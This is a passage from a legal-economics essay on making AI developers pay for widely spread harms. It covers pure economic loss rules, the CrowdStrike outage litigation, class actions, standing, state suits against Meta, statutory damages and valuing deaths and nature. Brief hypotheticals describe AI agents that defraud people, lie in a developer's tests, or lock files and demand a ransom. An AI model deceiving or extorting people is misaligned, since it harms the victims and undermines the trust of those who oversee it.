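Legislators have already lifted the bar on claims for purely financial losses from oil spills, because the people who suffer most from a spill often own nothing the oil touches. A fisherman may lose a season's income while his boat and nets stay clean.

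The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental body, compensate victims of spills from tankers. Their claims manual accepts pure economic loss if there is a sufficiently close link of causation between the contamination and the loss. Their staff consider four factors:

- how near the claimant's business is to the contamination
- how far the business depends on the affected resource
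- whether it had other sources of supply or other customers
- how far it forms part of the economy of the affected area.

A hotel on a polluted beach has a good claim, but a company that supplies the hotel from another region has a poor one. After the tanker *Braer* broke up off Shetland in 1993, Scottish judges rejected a claim by Landcatch, a mainland company that raised young salmon for Shetland's fish farms.

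The United States allows more of these claims under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Any claimant can recover lost profits or earning capacity due to damage to property or natural resources, even if they do not own the property, so *Robins* and *Testbank* no longer bar these claims. But judges must decide how indirect a loss can be and still count as "due to" the damage, and the Act lists no factors to help them.

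Both tests could apply to software, although nearness would have to mean dependence on the failed system. Suppose that a third of the client firms' lost profits, and a third of other people's losses, came from destroyed data and the rest from idle computers. Suppose also that 300,000 of the 3 million people earned most of their income through the client firms. If destroyed data counts as damaged property, which some courts would dispute, the developer would owe the following.

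| Rule | Client firms' losses ($1.7bn) | Other people's losses ($6bn) | Developer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar on financial loss | $1.7bn | $6bn | $7.7bn |
| Economic-loss rule | $0.7bn | Nothing | $0.7bn |
| Oil Pollution Act's test | $0.7bn | $2bn | $2.7bn |
| IOPC Funds' test | $1.7bn | $0.6bn | $2.3bn |

Under the oil rules, the developer would owe roughly a third of the full loss, which it could pay from its $5bn of assets and insurance. The IOPC Funds' test gives the more sensible result. A payment company that lost a day's income suffers equally whether the update wiped its computers or froze them, but under the Oil Pollution Act's test its claim would depend on which happened.

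### The Deepwater Horizon formula

Even under a generous rule, each claimant must prove why her income fell. The Deepwater Horizon settlement replaced that proof with a calculation. In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Besides the penalty and the payments for damage to nature, the oil company BP faced claims from a very large number of businesses. In 2012 it agreed to a settlement with no overall limit on its payments to them.

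Businesses in the worst-hit zones did not have to show that the spill had caused their losses. Most others could qualify based on their pattern of revenue. One version of the test required revenue to fall by at least 15% over three consecutive months between May and December 2010, compared with the same months in earlier years, and to recover by at least 10% in the same months of 2011. A café that took in $100,000 in the summer months of 2009, $80,000 in 2010 and $92,000 in 2011 would have qualified, because its revenue fell by 20% and then rose by 15%.

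A builder who happened to lose a big customer in 2010 and found another in 2011 would show the same pattern. BP complained that the claims administrator was paying businesses whose losses had nothing to do with the oil, and that he compared revenue and costs from different months, which could make an ordinary year look like a loss. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit told the trial court to reconsider the accounting complaint, and the administrator changed his method. BP lost on the complaint about unrelated losses in 2014, when the same court held that claimants who met the formula and swore that the spill had caused their losses did not need to supply further proof. The Supreme Court declined to hear BP's appeal.

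The courts were right to hold BP to its settlement. Its lawyers had accepted that a mechanical test would sometimes compensate the wrong people, and in exchange BP avoided years of separate trials. But a court that imposed such a test on an unwilling company would make it pay for harm it did not cause. Proportional liability does much the same in the hospital cases, but it reduces the payments to allow for doubt about causation.

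The formula would also need to measure losses over shorter periods for software failures. An outage that closes a shop for three days in a month costs it about 10% of that month's sales, which is less than the 15% fall that BP's settlement required over three months. Daily card payment records would show the loss clearly, and investigators could compare shops that used the failed software with similar shops that did not.

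### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells software that monitors its customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of banks, airlines and broadcasters. According to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, the estimated cost to the affected companies was $5.4bn. The insurer Parametrix made that estimate, which covered only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Nobody has blamed an AI agent, but this is otherwise the nearest real case to the update failure.

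Delta Air Lines suffered most visibly. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, and estimates its losses at over $500m. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, and CrowdStrike sued Delta.

Delta's main obstacle is its contract with CrowdStrike. Business software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to a fixed sum and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* describes both kinds of clause in the companies' June 2022 agreement. CrowdStrike says the limit is in the single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of what Delta claims to have lost.

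Delta therefore wants to recover in tort, where the contract might not bind it. A second version of the economic-loss rule in US courts prevents parties to a contract from using tort law to recover losses that the contract already deals with. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe applied it against some of Delta's claims. In the passages quoted by Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, she pointed out that two successful, sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule.

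The judge let other claims continue, the most important of which is gross negligence. Delta will have the chance to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent in pushing out the update, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). In Georgia, gross negligence means a failure to take even slight care, and a contract cannot normally excuse it. Delta alleges that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike says the claim survived because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. In March 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report.

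The passengers, by contrast, lost because the federal Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline services, pre-empted their claims (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2025). A CrowdStrike statement (2025) quotes the judge's view that suing a supplier instead of the airline makes no difference. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) lists the expenses the passengers claimed, including new flights, hotel rooms, medication and missed work. These are mostly pure economic losses, but the court did not need the economic-loss rule to decide the case.

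The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May with the single word "affirmed". The passengers asked the full court to reconsider, stressing the physical injuries and distress they had suffered while stranded (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). By 22 September one of them had asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeal courts disagree about how far the Act reaches (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

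Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* overstates the ruling's reach in concluding that it has effectively protected CrowdStrike from consumer suits over its customers' disruptions, because the Airline Deregulation Act covers only airline services. A shopper or a bank's customer could still sue, but would face the economic-loss rule.

Delta covered some of the passengers' losses by paying for refunds, hotels and meals. In principle, an airline can compensate its passengers and then recover the money from the supplier that caused the disruption, so that one lawsuit replaces a million lawsuits by passengers. The low liability limit in the contract prevents this, so the airline or its insurers bear the cost.

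Insurers have paid some companies. United Airlines says seven of its insurers covered their shares of its outage losses, but an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay its $5m share (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite says third parties have already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4bn.

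CrowdStrike has paid very little so far. Its annual report lists expenses from the incident, after insurance, of $60m in the year to January 2025 and $118m in the following year. These expenses include legal and advisory fees and total about 3% of the estimated losses. The company's settlement offers to customers were too small to be material to its accounts, and its insurers are covering them entirely. A shareholders' lawsuit failed in January 2026.

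CrowdStrike (2026) also told investors that it had offered customers discounts and free extras after the incident, and that new sales were taking longer to close, though it had kept most of its customers. This commercial pressure gives the company a reason to take more care, but it comes from customers, who may give little thought to a stranded passenger's losses.

### AI inside common software

A company that builds AI into widely used software will probably sell that software on similar terms. Suppose each of the 10,000 firms in the update failure pays the software supplier $10,000 a year, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. The firms could recover at most $100m of their $1.7bn losses from the supplier. They could also sue the developer, with whom they have no contract, but under the assumptions in the table the economic-loss rule would limit their recovery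 to $0.7bn. The 3 million other people would get nothing from either company.

There is a reasonable case for these limits between businesses. The same update hit United, which cancelled about 1,500 flights, less than a quarter of Delta's total. Part of the difference may come from how each airline ran its computers, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta rejected their offers of help. If CrowdStrike had to insure every customer's profits, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. A hospital that buys an AI scheduling system can keep a manual backup, and it knows better than the seller what a lost day would cost.

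That argument does not apply to people outside the contract. A stranded passenger did not choose the airline's security software and could not have negotiated a higher liability limit. When a company and its customer agree on a low limit, they save money partly at the expense of people like that passenger.

The gap between the losses a failure causes and what the supplier must pay grows as more people depend on the same system. Computer Weekly compares the CrowdStrike outage with one in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, where a small change to a configuration file disrupted websites for millions of people. Coding agents can make such changes much more often than human engineers, and many suppliers may use the same agent. Each supplier then has little reason to consider whether its choice of agent increases the number of systems that could fail together, because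 neither its customers' contracts nor tort law makes it pay for most of the resulting losses.

A close-link test for essential software, like the one the IOPC Funds use, would correct much of this. Legislators are better placed than judges to introduce it because they can list the services it covers and require insurance at the same time. Contract terms that exclude or limit liability would also need to be ineffective against harmed consumers, as they already are under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive for the harms it covers.

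### When the agent behaves like a wrongdoer

Under *Ultramares* and *Robins*, a careless developer owes nothing to someone its agent defrauds. Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care would lift the bar on recovering purely financial losses only where an agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. He compares the developer with a stock trader whose talking parrot escapes and seems to predict the markets. Nobody thinks the trader should pay a stranger who buys shares on the parrot's advice. The developer of the fraudulent agent seems to deserve different treatment, but existing doctrine treats the two cases alike.

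He rejects a general duty not to cause financial loss as far too broad. Even a duty not to enable fraud would be too broad, because it would expose a programming teacher to liability if a pupil became an online fraudster.

He suggests that developers' voluntary promises to governments should prevent them from denying responsibility, but he concedes that a victim could rarely show that she had relied on those promises. His argument from *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) is stronger. In that case, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who had deceived it. The loss was purely financial, and a dissenting judge would have rejected the claim for that reason. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A developer whose own tests show its model lying is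 in a similar position, and it has a further connection to the harm because it made the model.

The proposal could also cover the cost of investigating an agent's intrusion when the agent has damaged nothing. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that using a company's computers without permission is not a trespass unless it damages them or impairs how they work. Ramakrishnan would let judges borrow from the federal hacking statute to define a new duty for such intrusions.

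One objection is that this brings back indeterminate liability. The objection hardly applies to the direct victims of a fraud, who each dealt with the agent and lost what they handed over. But suppose an agent steals $50m from a payroll company, which then can't pay 100,000 workers, who can't pay their rent. If the duty covered every financial loss from criminal behaviour, the company, the workers and their landlords could all sue. Ramakrishnan sees a related danger in claims by people who trusted an agent unreasonably, and leaves that question open. A court could limit the duty to people whom the agent deceived or whose systems it entered.

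With that limit, the proposal would not let the 3 million people in the update failure recover their losses, because the agent's coding mistake was unintentional and it had no dealings with them. Even if the agent had deliberately locked the client firms' files and demanded a ransom, only the firms could recover their lost profits.

The limit is also awkward because it would let a person who loses $2,000 to an agent's lie sue the developer, but not a person who loses the same amount to an agent's mistake, even though both developers were merely careless. Tort law makes the same distinction between human fraudsters and careless accountants, but there the defendants themselves behaved differently. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer made the agent and its tendencies, but that is equally true when the agent blunders. The better reason for the distinction is that fraud targets particular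 people, so a court can tell who may sue.

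## Adding up and valuing losses spread over many people

The update failure cost 3 million people $2,000 each. Even if a legislature lifted the bar on claims for purely financial loss, hardly any of them would sue alone. A software expert who could explain what the coding agent did wrong might charge $50,000. American claimants normally pay their own costs even when they win, so a person who hired that expert and recovered her $2,000 would end up $48,000 poorer than if she had not sued. Small-claims courts are cheap, but they offer little help in obtaining a developer's logs. If all 3 million people sued separately, half-hour hearings would keep 750 judges busy for a year.

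So the developer would pay almost nothing for $6bn of harm, although a single bank that lost $6bn would certainly sue. Richard Posner, who was also a federal appeals judge, wrote in a 2004 case about loans to 17 million taxpayers that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $25".

### Suing as a group

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A US federal judge can let a class seek damages only if she finds that the questions its members share outweigh the ones that differ between them. Everyone in the group then belongs to the class unless they opt out. If 3 million people split the $50,000 cost of the expert, each pays less than two cents. A lawyer who takes a quarter of a $6bn award earns $1.5bn, so the claimants would have no trouble finding a lawyer.

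The financial losses in the update failure suit this procedure well, because one agent made one mistake and whether the developer was careless is the same question for everybody. The procedure suits the hospital deaths badly, because the 192 families whose relatives' deaths nobody can explain would face an objection the Supreme Court raised in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). The Court rejected a class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposure, illnesses and smoking histories differed so much.

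A class action can only combine claims that are each valid on their own, so if the economic-loss rule bars each of 3 million claims, combining them doesn't help. Senator Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act might change that because, according to Barnes & Thornburg, it would let people sue AI developers for financial harm.

Companies can also stop their own customers from forming a class. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about $30.22 of sales tax on phones that the company had advertised as free. Their contract required each customer to go to private arbitration alone, and the Supreme Court enforced that requirement. An AI company can put the same clause in its terms of service, but the clause can't bind people who never agreed to it, so they keep the right to sue together.

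Winning doesn't guarantee that the money reaches the victims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, found in a 2019 study that on average only about 4% of the people notified of a consumer settlement claimed their share. At that rate, 120,000 of the 3 million would collect a total of $240m, and if the developer kept the rest it would pay 4% of the harm. Judges can prevent the developer from keeping the rest by approving only settlements with a fixed total, which is divided among the people who file claims or partly given to charity. In Shavell's theory the developer's incentive is the same whoever receives the money, but for Weinrib a payment to charity doesn't repair anyone's loss.

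The EU has a more cautious version. Under a 2020 directive on representative actions, in force in practice since June 2023, only approved bodies such as consumer organisations can sue. They can do so over breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act. Each country decides whether its own consumers must opt in or opt out, which largely determines how many take part. When the British consumer group Which? sued a retailer over price-fixing of football shirts in 2007, people had to opt in, and only about 130 did. The directive covers consumers, not businesses, so it would not help the 10,000 firms. It also creates no new right to compensation, so a German consumer with a purely financial loss would still have no claim.

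English judges have blocked the simplest way of valuing a class's losses, which is to award everyone the same amount. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner sued over Google's secret tracking of about 4 million iPhone users. He suggested damages of £750 each, or £3bn in total, without proof of what had happened to any of them. The UK Supreme Court held that the data protection statute required proof of damage to each person.

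### Risk that has not become harm

US federal courts impose a similar condition on every claimant. The defendant in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) was a credit-reporting company that had put alerts in people's files because their names resembled names on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A jury awarded a class of 8,185 people $60m, later cut to $40m (National Law Review, 2021). The Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four.

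In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court divided the class by what had happened to each person's file. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) explains that the company had sent 1,853 people's reports to other businesses, which was close enough to defamation to count as real harm. The other 6,332 people had alerts in their files that no outsider had seen, so they lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, which requires a concrete injury.

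Those 6,332 people argued that the company might have sent out their reports at any time. The Court replied that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to stop the danger, but not damages (Alston & Bird's *Supreme Court Hardens Concrete Injury* (2021)). Legislators cannot remove this limit by creating a right to sue. JD Supra's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* quotes an example in which a company pollutes land in Maine. Congress can let the landowner sue for a fixed sum, but a person in Hawaii whom the pollution never touched cannot sue in federal court, even if the statute allows it.

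The ruling has a large effect on AI cases because much of the danger is harm that might happen. If a chatbot would falsely describe a plumber as a convicted fraudster, he cannot get damages in a federal court until somebody asks it about him. The people whom the update failure put at risk of a $1tn catastrophe could not claim anything for that risk either. Every member of a class needs standing to recover damages, as BCLP's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* notes, so lawyers cannot include unharmed people to increase the total.

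Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent that the federal limits do not apply to state courts. Some states will hear a claim based on the breach of a statute alone, so *TransUnion* may move these cases to state courts rather than end them.

### Lawsuits by states

Most states have consumer-protection statutes that let the attorney general sue a company for deceiving the public and collect a penalty for the state. The attorney general does not need to find claimants or prove what each of them lost.

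Twenty-nine states used such statutes in 2023 to sue Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to addict children and had hidden the risks. Meta denied this. In August 2026, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17bn over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). It also accepted a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. The payment rises if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms.

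Meta's $17 billion settlement covers 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, compares it with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201bn. Spread over ten years, the payments would take less than 1% of that revenue each year. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) predicts that the design changes will affect the company more than the payments will, which seems right. Some of the money will fund youth mental health programmes, but no injured teenager receives a share for their own injury.

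An attorney general could sue the developer in the update failure if it had misled customers about its testing. But this route requires deception or some other breach of a statute. A developer that honestly described its agent as unreliable would not have deceived anyone, but the 3 million people would have lost just as much.

### Public nuisance and the opioid cases

Governments have therefore turned to the much older claim of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or a clean river. A judge can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay for ending it, a remedy called abatement. The state doesn't have to prove which people the defendant harmed.

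US states, counties and cities brought thousands of these claims against companies that made, shipped or sold opioid painkillers. Most companies settled. Johnson & Johnson and the three largest drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26bn, and settlements across the industry have passed $50bn. These deals show how strong the pressure to settle was, but they are weak evidence that the legal theory was sound, and two state supreme courts later rejected it.

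In Oklahoma, a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465m, the estimated cost of one year of treatment and prevention. The state's highest court reversed the ruling in 2021. It reasoned that the company no longer controlled the pills once it had sold them, and that an overdose injures a particular patient rather than a right that everyone shares. The judges also objected that Johnson & Johnson had sold only about 3% of the state's prescription opioids but had to pay for the harm from all of them. A 3% share of the award would have been about $14m. They feared that nuisance claims would displace product liability law and let judges make policy that belongs to legislators.

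The 2024 Ohio ruling was narrower because it rests on the wording of one statute. A federal judge had ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two counties about $650m over 15 years. Ohio's supreme court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, even when a county asks only for abatement. The ruling therefore offers little guidance in states without a similar law.

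A New Mexico judge accepted the theory against Meta in August 2026. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) quotes Judge Bryan Biedscheid comparing the company's platforms to a factory whose pollution drifts into the common air, because the harm to children reaches their families, schools and hospitals. Meta had argued that it did not interfere with any public right and that young people also use other apps. Meta plans to appeal. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that $420m of the $567m is for treatment. The judge also ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots. But he refused to order changes to its algorithms, infinite scrolling and autoplay, partly because such an order could breach the constitutional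 protection of free speech.

Oklahoma's point about control would apply to some AI developers more than others. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in much the same position as a drug maker whose pills have left the factory. One that runs the model on its own computers can change or stop it at any time, as Meta can with Instagram. Both could still object that the harm is individual.

The update failure would make a poor nuisance case because it ended within days and left little for a judge to abate. The judge might order the developer to pay for backup systems in hospitals, but abatement would not replace the $6bn that people had already lost. The earlier example of automated accounts flooding a public complaints service would make a better case, since the interference continues and the service belongs to everyone.

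### What juries found about social media

Meta also faces lawsuits from individual users, who must prove both cause and loss. The first reached a verdict in Los Angeles in March 2026. Kaley, aged 20, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). In California, a substantial factor need not be the only cause, so the jury could reach this finding even if other things in her life had contributed to the harm. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and has appealed.

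In the social media harms trial against Meta and Google, the jury awarded $3m in compensatory and $3m in punitive damages and held Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2m. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the plaintiff's lawyer showing jurors a jar of sweets, each standing for $1bn of the companies' worth. He admitted afterwards that he had expected a larger award. AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) gives Meta's 2025 profit as about $60bn, a rate at which the company earns $4.2m in less than 40 minutes.

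The number of claimants could change that. Reuters' *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit* reports that more than 3,300 similar lawsuits were pending in California's state courts in May 2026. If each ended in a $6m award, the total would be about $20bn. That is unlikely, because lawyers choose the early cases as tests and other claimants may have weaker evidence of cause. The Kentucky school district, which has about 1,600 students, had asked for more than $60m and settled for $27m, or about $17,000 per student.

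The companies have been settling before juries can decide more cases. By 31 October 2026 Meta had settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). So only one jury has yet found that a platform's design injured a particular user, and an appeal court may overturn that finding.

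### Fixed sums per violation

Legislators can spare victims from having to prove loss by setting fixed damages for each violation. This works well when a wrong is real but hard to value, like the misuse of somebody's fingerprints. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, for example, lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one.

Damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act depend on what counts as a violation. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her finger to see her payslips and use a work computer. She said the company had not obtained the consent the Act requires. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17bn to about 9,500 workers,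 or roughly $1.8m each. The majority thought the Act's wording was clear, but said judges could award less and invited legislators to reconsider the law.

In 2024 Illinois lawmakers amended the law so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. That cuts the bill for 9,500 workers to $9.5m at the lower rate. White Castle settled for about $9.4m.

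The same effect appears in New Mexico with penalties that go to the state. The jury in its child-safety case found 75,000 violations by Meta, which at the maximum of $5,000 each made a penalty of $375m (ConsumerAffairs, *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*). In September 2026 another jury, considering Facebook's promises about privacy and content, found 43.9 million violations, about 21 for every resident of the state. At the same rate, the penalty would have been $219.5bn. Judge Francis Mathew cut it to $25bn, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *No corporation is too powerful*). Meta says it will win on appeal. Its lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them (Boston 25 News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

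Mathew's cut made the penalty less extreme, but it also shows how little the statutory price affected the final amount. The state had asked for $35bn to $40bn, and Meta had proposed at most $3.45bn. When a judge chooses a number between those positions, the count of violations mainly determines the maximum penalty.

New Jersey may apply the same method to chatbots. Its Assembly Bill A5607 would make a provider strictly liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, and would let the attorney general seek $5,000 per violation. Users could sue over breaches of the bill's privacy rules for their actual losses or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that the bill cleared its first committee on 19 October 2026 and was waiting in the Appropriations Committee in early November. The Electronic Privacy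 Information Center, a campaign group, supports it. Scott Christie, a lawyer, warns that claimants could win perhaps millions of dollars in a single lawsuit without proving any harm.

His estimate could prove low. Suppose a provider unlawfully uses the chats of a million New Jersey users for advertising, and each user had 200 conversations. The provider would owe $5bn if a court counted one violation per person, but $1tn if it counted each conversation, as the *Cothron* majority counted each scan. The bill's drafters could settle how to count violations with a sentence like the one Illinois added. Another New Jersey bill would count every instance of making a prohibited relationship chatbot available as a separate violation, at up to $25,000 each (BillTrack50).

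A fixed sum should exceed the average harm only if companies often escape liability, which is also Polinsky and Shavell's condition for punitive damages. For the update failure, $5,000 for each of the 3 million people affected would come to $15bn, two and a half times their total losses. If the statute instead treated the faulty update as one violation, the developer would owe $5,000 in total.

### The price of a death

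Courts value a death at less than regulators do. In a wrongful-death case, the family recovers its own losses, mainly the income and help the dead person would have provided, and in many states something for lost companionship. Most US courts award nothing for the dead person's own lost years of life, so the family of a retired patient of 85 may receive very little. As a rough guide to awards, the fund that Congress created for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks paid an average of about $2m per death.

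Regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is based on the price people put on small risks. If 100,000 workers each need an extra $137 a year to accept a 1-in-100,000 higher chance of dying at work, their employer pays $13.7m for each expected death, which is the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2024 prices. The table applies each price to the provable deaths in the update failure and to all the extra deaths that day.

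| Price per death | 8 provable deaths | 40 extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $2m (average from the September 11 fund) | $16m | $80m |
| $6m (the award assumed earlier) | $48m | $240m |
| $13.7m (value of a statistical life) | $110m | $548m |

The largest bill is 34 times the smallest, partly because the methods value a death differently and partly because courts differ on whether to accept statistical proof of cause. The regulators' figure is better for setting incentives, because a developer that pays only for lost wages has too little reason to protect pensioners and children. Kip Viscusi, the economist who has done most to estimate that figure, opposes using it to compensate families, since hardly anyone would buy that much insurance on a relative's life. Setting incentives and compensating families conflict only if the family must receive everything the developer pays.

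Wage data from healthy workers may also overstate the loss when the victims were already close to death, as some of the hospital patients would have been. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tested a value 37% lower for people over 70, but abandoned the idea after a public outcry. The method also cannot put a monetary value on human extinction, because it relies on people trading small risks for money.

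### The price of damaged nature

Nobody owns a wild sea otter, so nobody can sue for its death as its owner. Under the Oil Pollution Act and similar US statutes, federal, state and tribal officials act as trustees for wildlife and public land. They can recover the cost of restoring what a spill damaged and the value the public loses until it is restored, and they must spend the money on restoration.

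Part of that value has no market price. Many Americans who will never visit Alaska would still pay something to keep its coast clean. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the state hired the economist Richard Carson and colleagues to measure this value with a survey method called contingent valuation. They interviewed 1,043 people face to face, described the damage, and proposed a programme of escort ships to prevent another such spill over the next ten years. Each person then voted for or against the programme at a randomly assigned one-off tax of between $10 and $120. The median household was willing to pay about $31. Across some 90 million households, that came to $2.8bn, which the team presented as a cautious estimate. Exxon had by then settled the governments' civil claims for $900m.

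Economists working with Exxon attacked the use of surveys to value such harms. In the best-known experiment, researchers asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded in 1994 that such answers express general goodwill towards a cause, and that a number from these surveys is worse than no number. Defenders pointed out that the bird researchers had recruited people in shopping malls and had described even the largest loss as about 2% of the birds. In 1993, a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow judged that careful surveys could give courts a starting point. It recommended interviewing people in person, asking how they would vote on a specific tax, and checking that they would pay more to prevent larger harms.

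Economists applied those recommendations after Deepwater Horizon and reported the results in *Science* in 2017. Some respondents read about a smaller set of injuries from the spill, and others about a larger set that added dolphins and deep-water corals. Households would pay an average of $136 to prevent the smaller set and $153 to prevent the larger. The second figure amounts to $17.2bn nationally. The average was only an eighth higher for the larger set, so the result only partly resolved the critics' objection. The trustees based their claim on the cost of restoration projects instead, and BP agreed to pay up to $8.8bn for damage to natural resources.

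### AI harms with no measure or no claimant

Surveys could in principle value a loss of public trust. Suppose researchers found that each US household would pay $20 to avoid a year in which cloned voices made every phone call suspect. With about 130 million households, the loss would be $2.6bn. But people can picture an oiled bird more easily than a fall in trust, so their answers would probably be even less sensitive to the size of the harm than answers about birds were. And no statute makes an official a trustee for trust between strangers, so nobody could collect the money. Public nuisance is the closest claim, but a court would have to accept that people have a common right to believe what they hear on the phone.

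A person can sue for defamation when a chatbot falsely accuses him of a crime, although Mark Walters, a radio host, lost such a case against OpenAI in 2025, partly because the only reader of the false claim had not believed it. If a chatbot gives a million people the wrong explanation of how vaccines work, usually none of them has a claim. Each is only a little worse informed, and a court would have to work out what each would otherwise have believed and done. American legislators also have limited room to create a claim, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the constitutional protection of speech has no general exception for lies. People can still sue if the mistake leads to an injury that courts already recognise, such as a child catching measles, but her parents would have to prove that the chatbot contributed to their decision not to vaccinate her.

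Lost work is the reverse case, because the loss is easy to measure. If a company replaces 500 translators with an AI model, their payslips show what each one loses. But losing work to a competitor has never been a legal wrong in itself. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had set up nearby and forced them to cut their fees, but the judges held that they had no claim. William Bishop's argument about offsetting gains supports the same answer today, since customers gain much of what the translators lose. His argument does not cover the months a translator spends unemployed, when her skills help nobody. A government can pay for those months through unemployment benefits and retraining, and can tax the companies that gain, without a court deciding who wronged her.

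## How fines and criminal penalties count harm

A fine doesn't require claimants, which removes the main obstacle to charging for 3 million losses of $2,000 each. But legislators still have to decide how judges and regulators set the amount. Some fines depend on the loss caused, a physical quantity such as barrels of oil spilled, the risk the offender created, or the offender's turnover. Others have only a flat maximum.

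### Fines tied to the loss

A company convicted of a federal felony in the United States normally faces a fine of at most $500,000. Section 3571(d) of the federal criminal code lets a judge impose a fine of up to twice the offender's gross gain or twice the gross loss to other people, whichever is greater.

The section has no bar on purely financial loss, so the $6bn that 3 million people lost counts in full. It counts gross loss, so extra trade at the café next door probably wouldn't reduce the total. The maximum fine for the update failure is therefore $15.4bn, twice the $7.7bn loss. The hospital deaths add only the financial losses they caused other people.

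The developer must first have committed a crime, and careless coding is not a federal crime. Lying about its tests to win the supplier's business could be wire fraud, but prosecutors would still have to show that the $7.7bn resulted from the lie, for instance because the supplier would have refused an untested agent.

They would also have to convince a jury of the amount. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a company had stored mercury without a permit, an offence with a maximum fine of $50,000 a day. Court officials counted 762 days and calculated a maximum of $38.1m, while the company argued that it could owe no more than $50,000 (Chan Robles' *Southern Union Co. v. United States*). The Supreme Court ruled for the company by six votes to three, holding that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine (SCOTUSblog's *Southern Union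 Company v. United States*). The rule applies when the fine is large enough to give the defendant a right to a jury (Willamette Law Online's *Southern Union Co. v. U.S*, 2012), as a fine of $15.4bn clearly would be.

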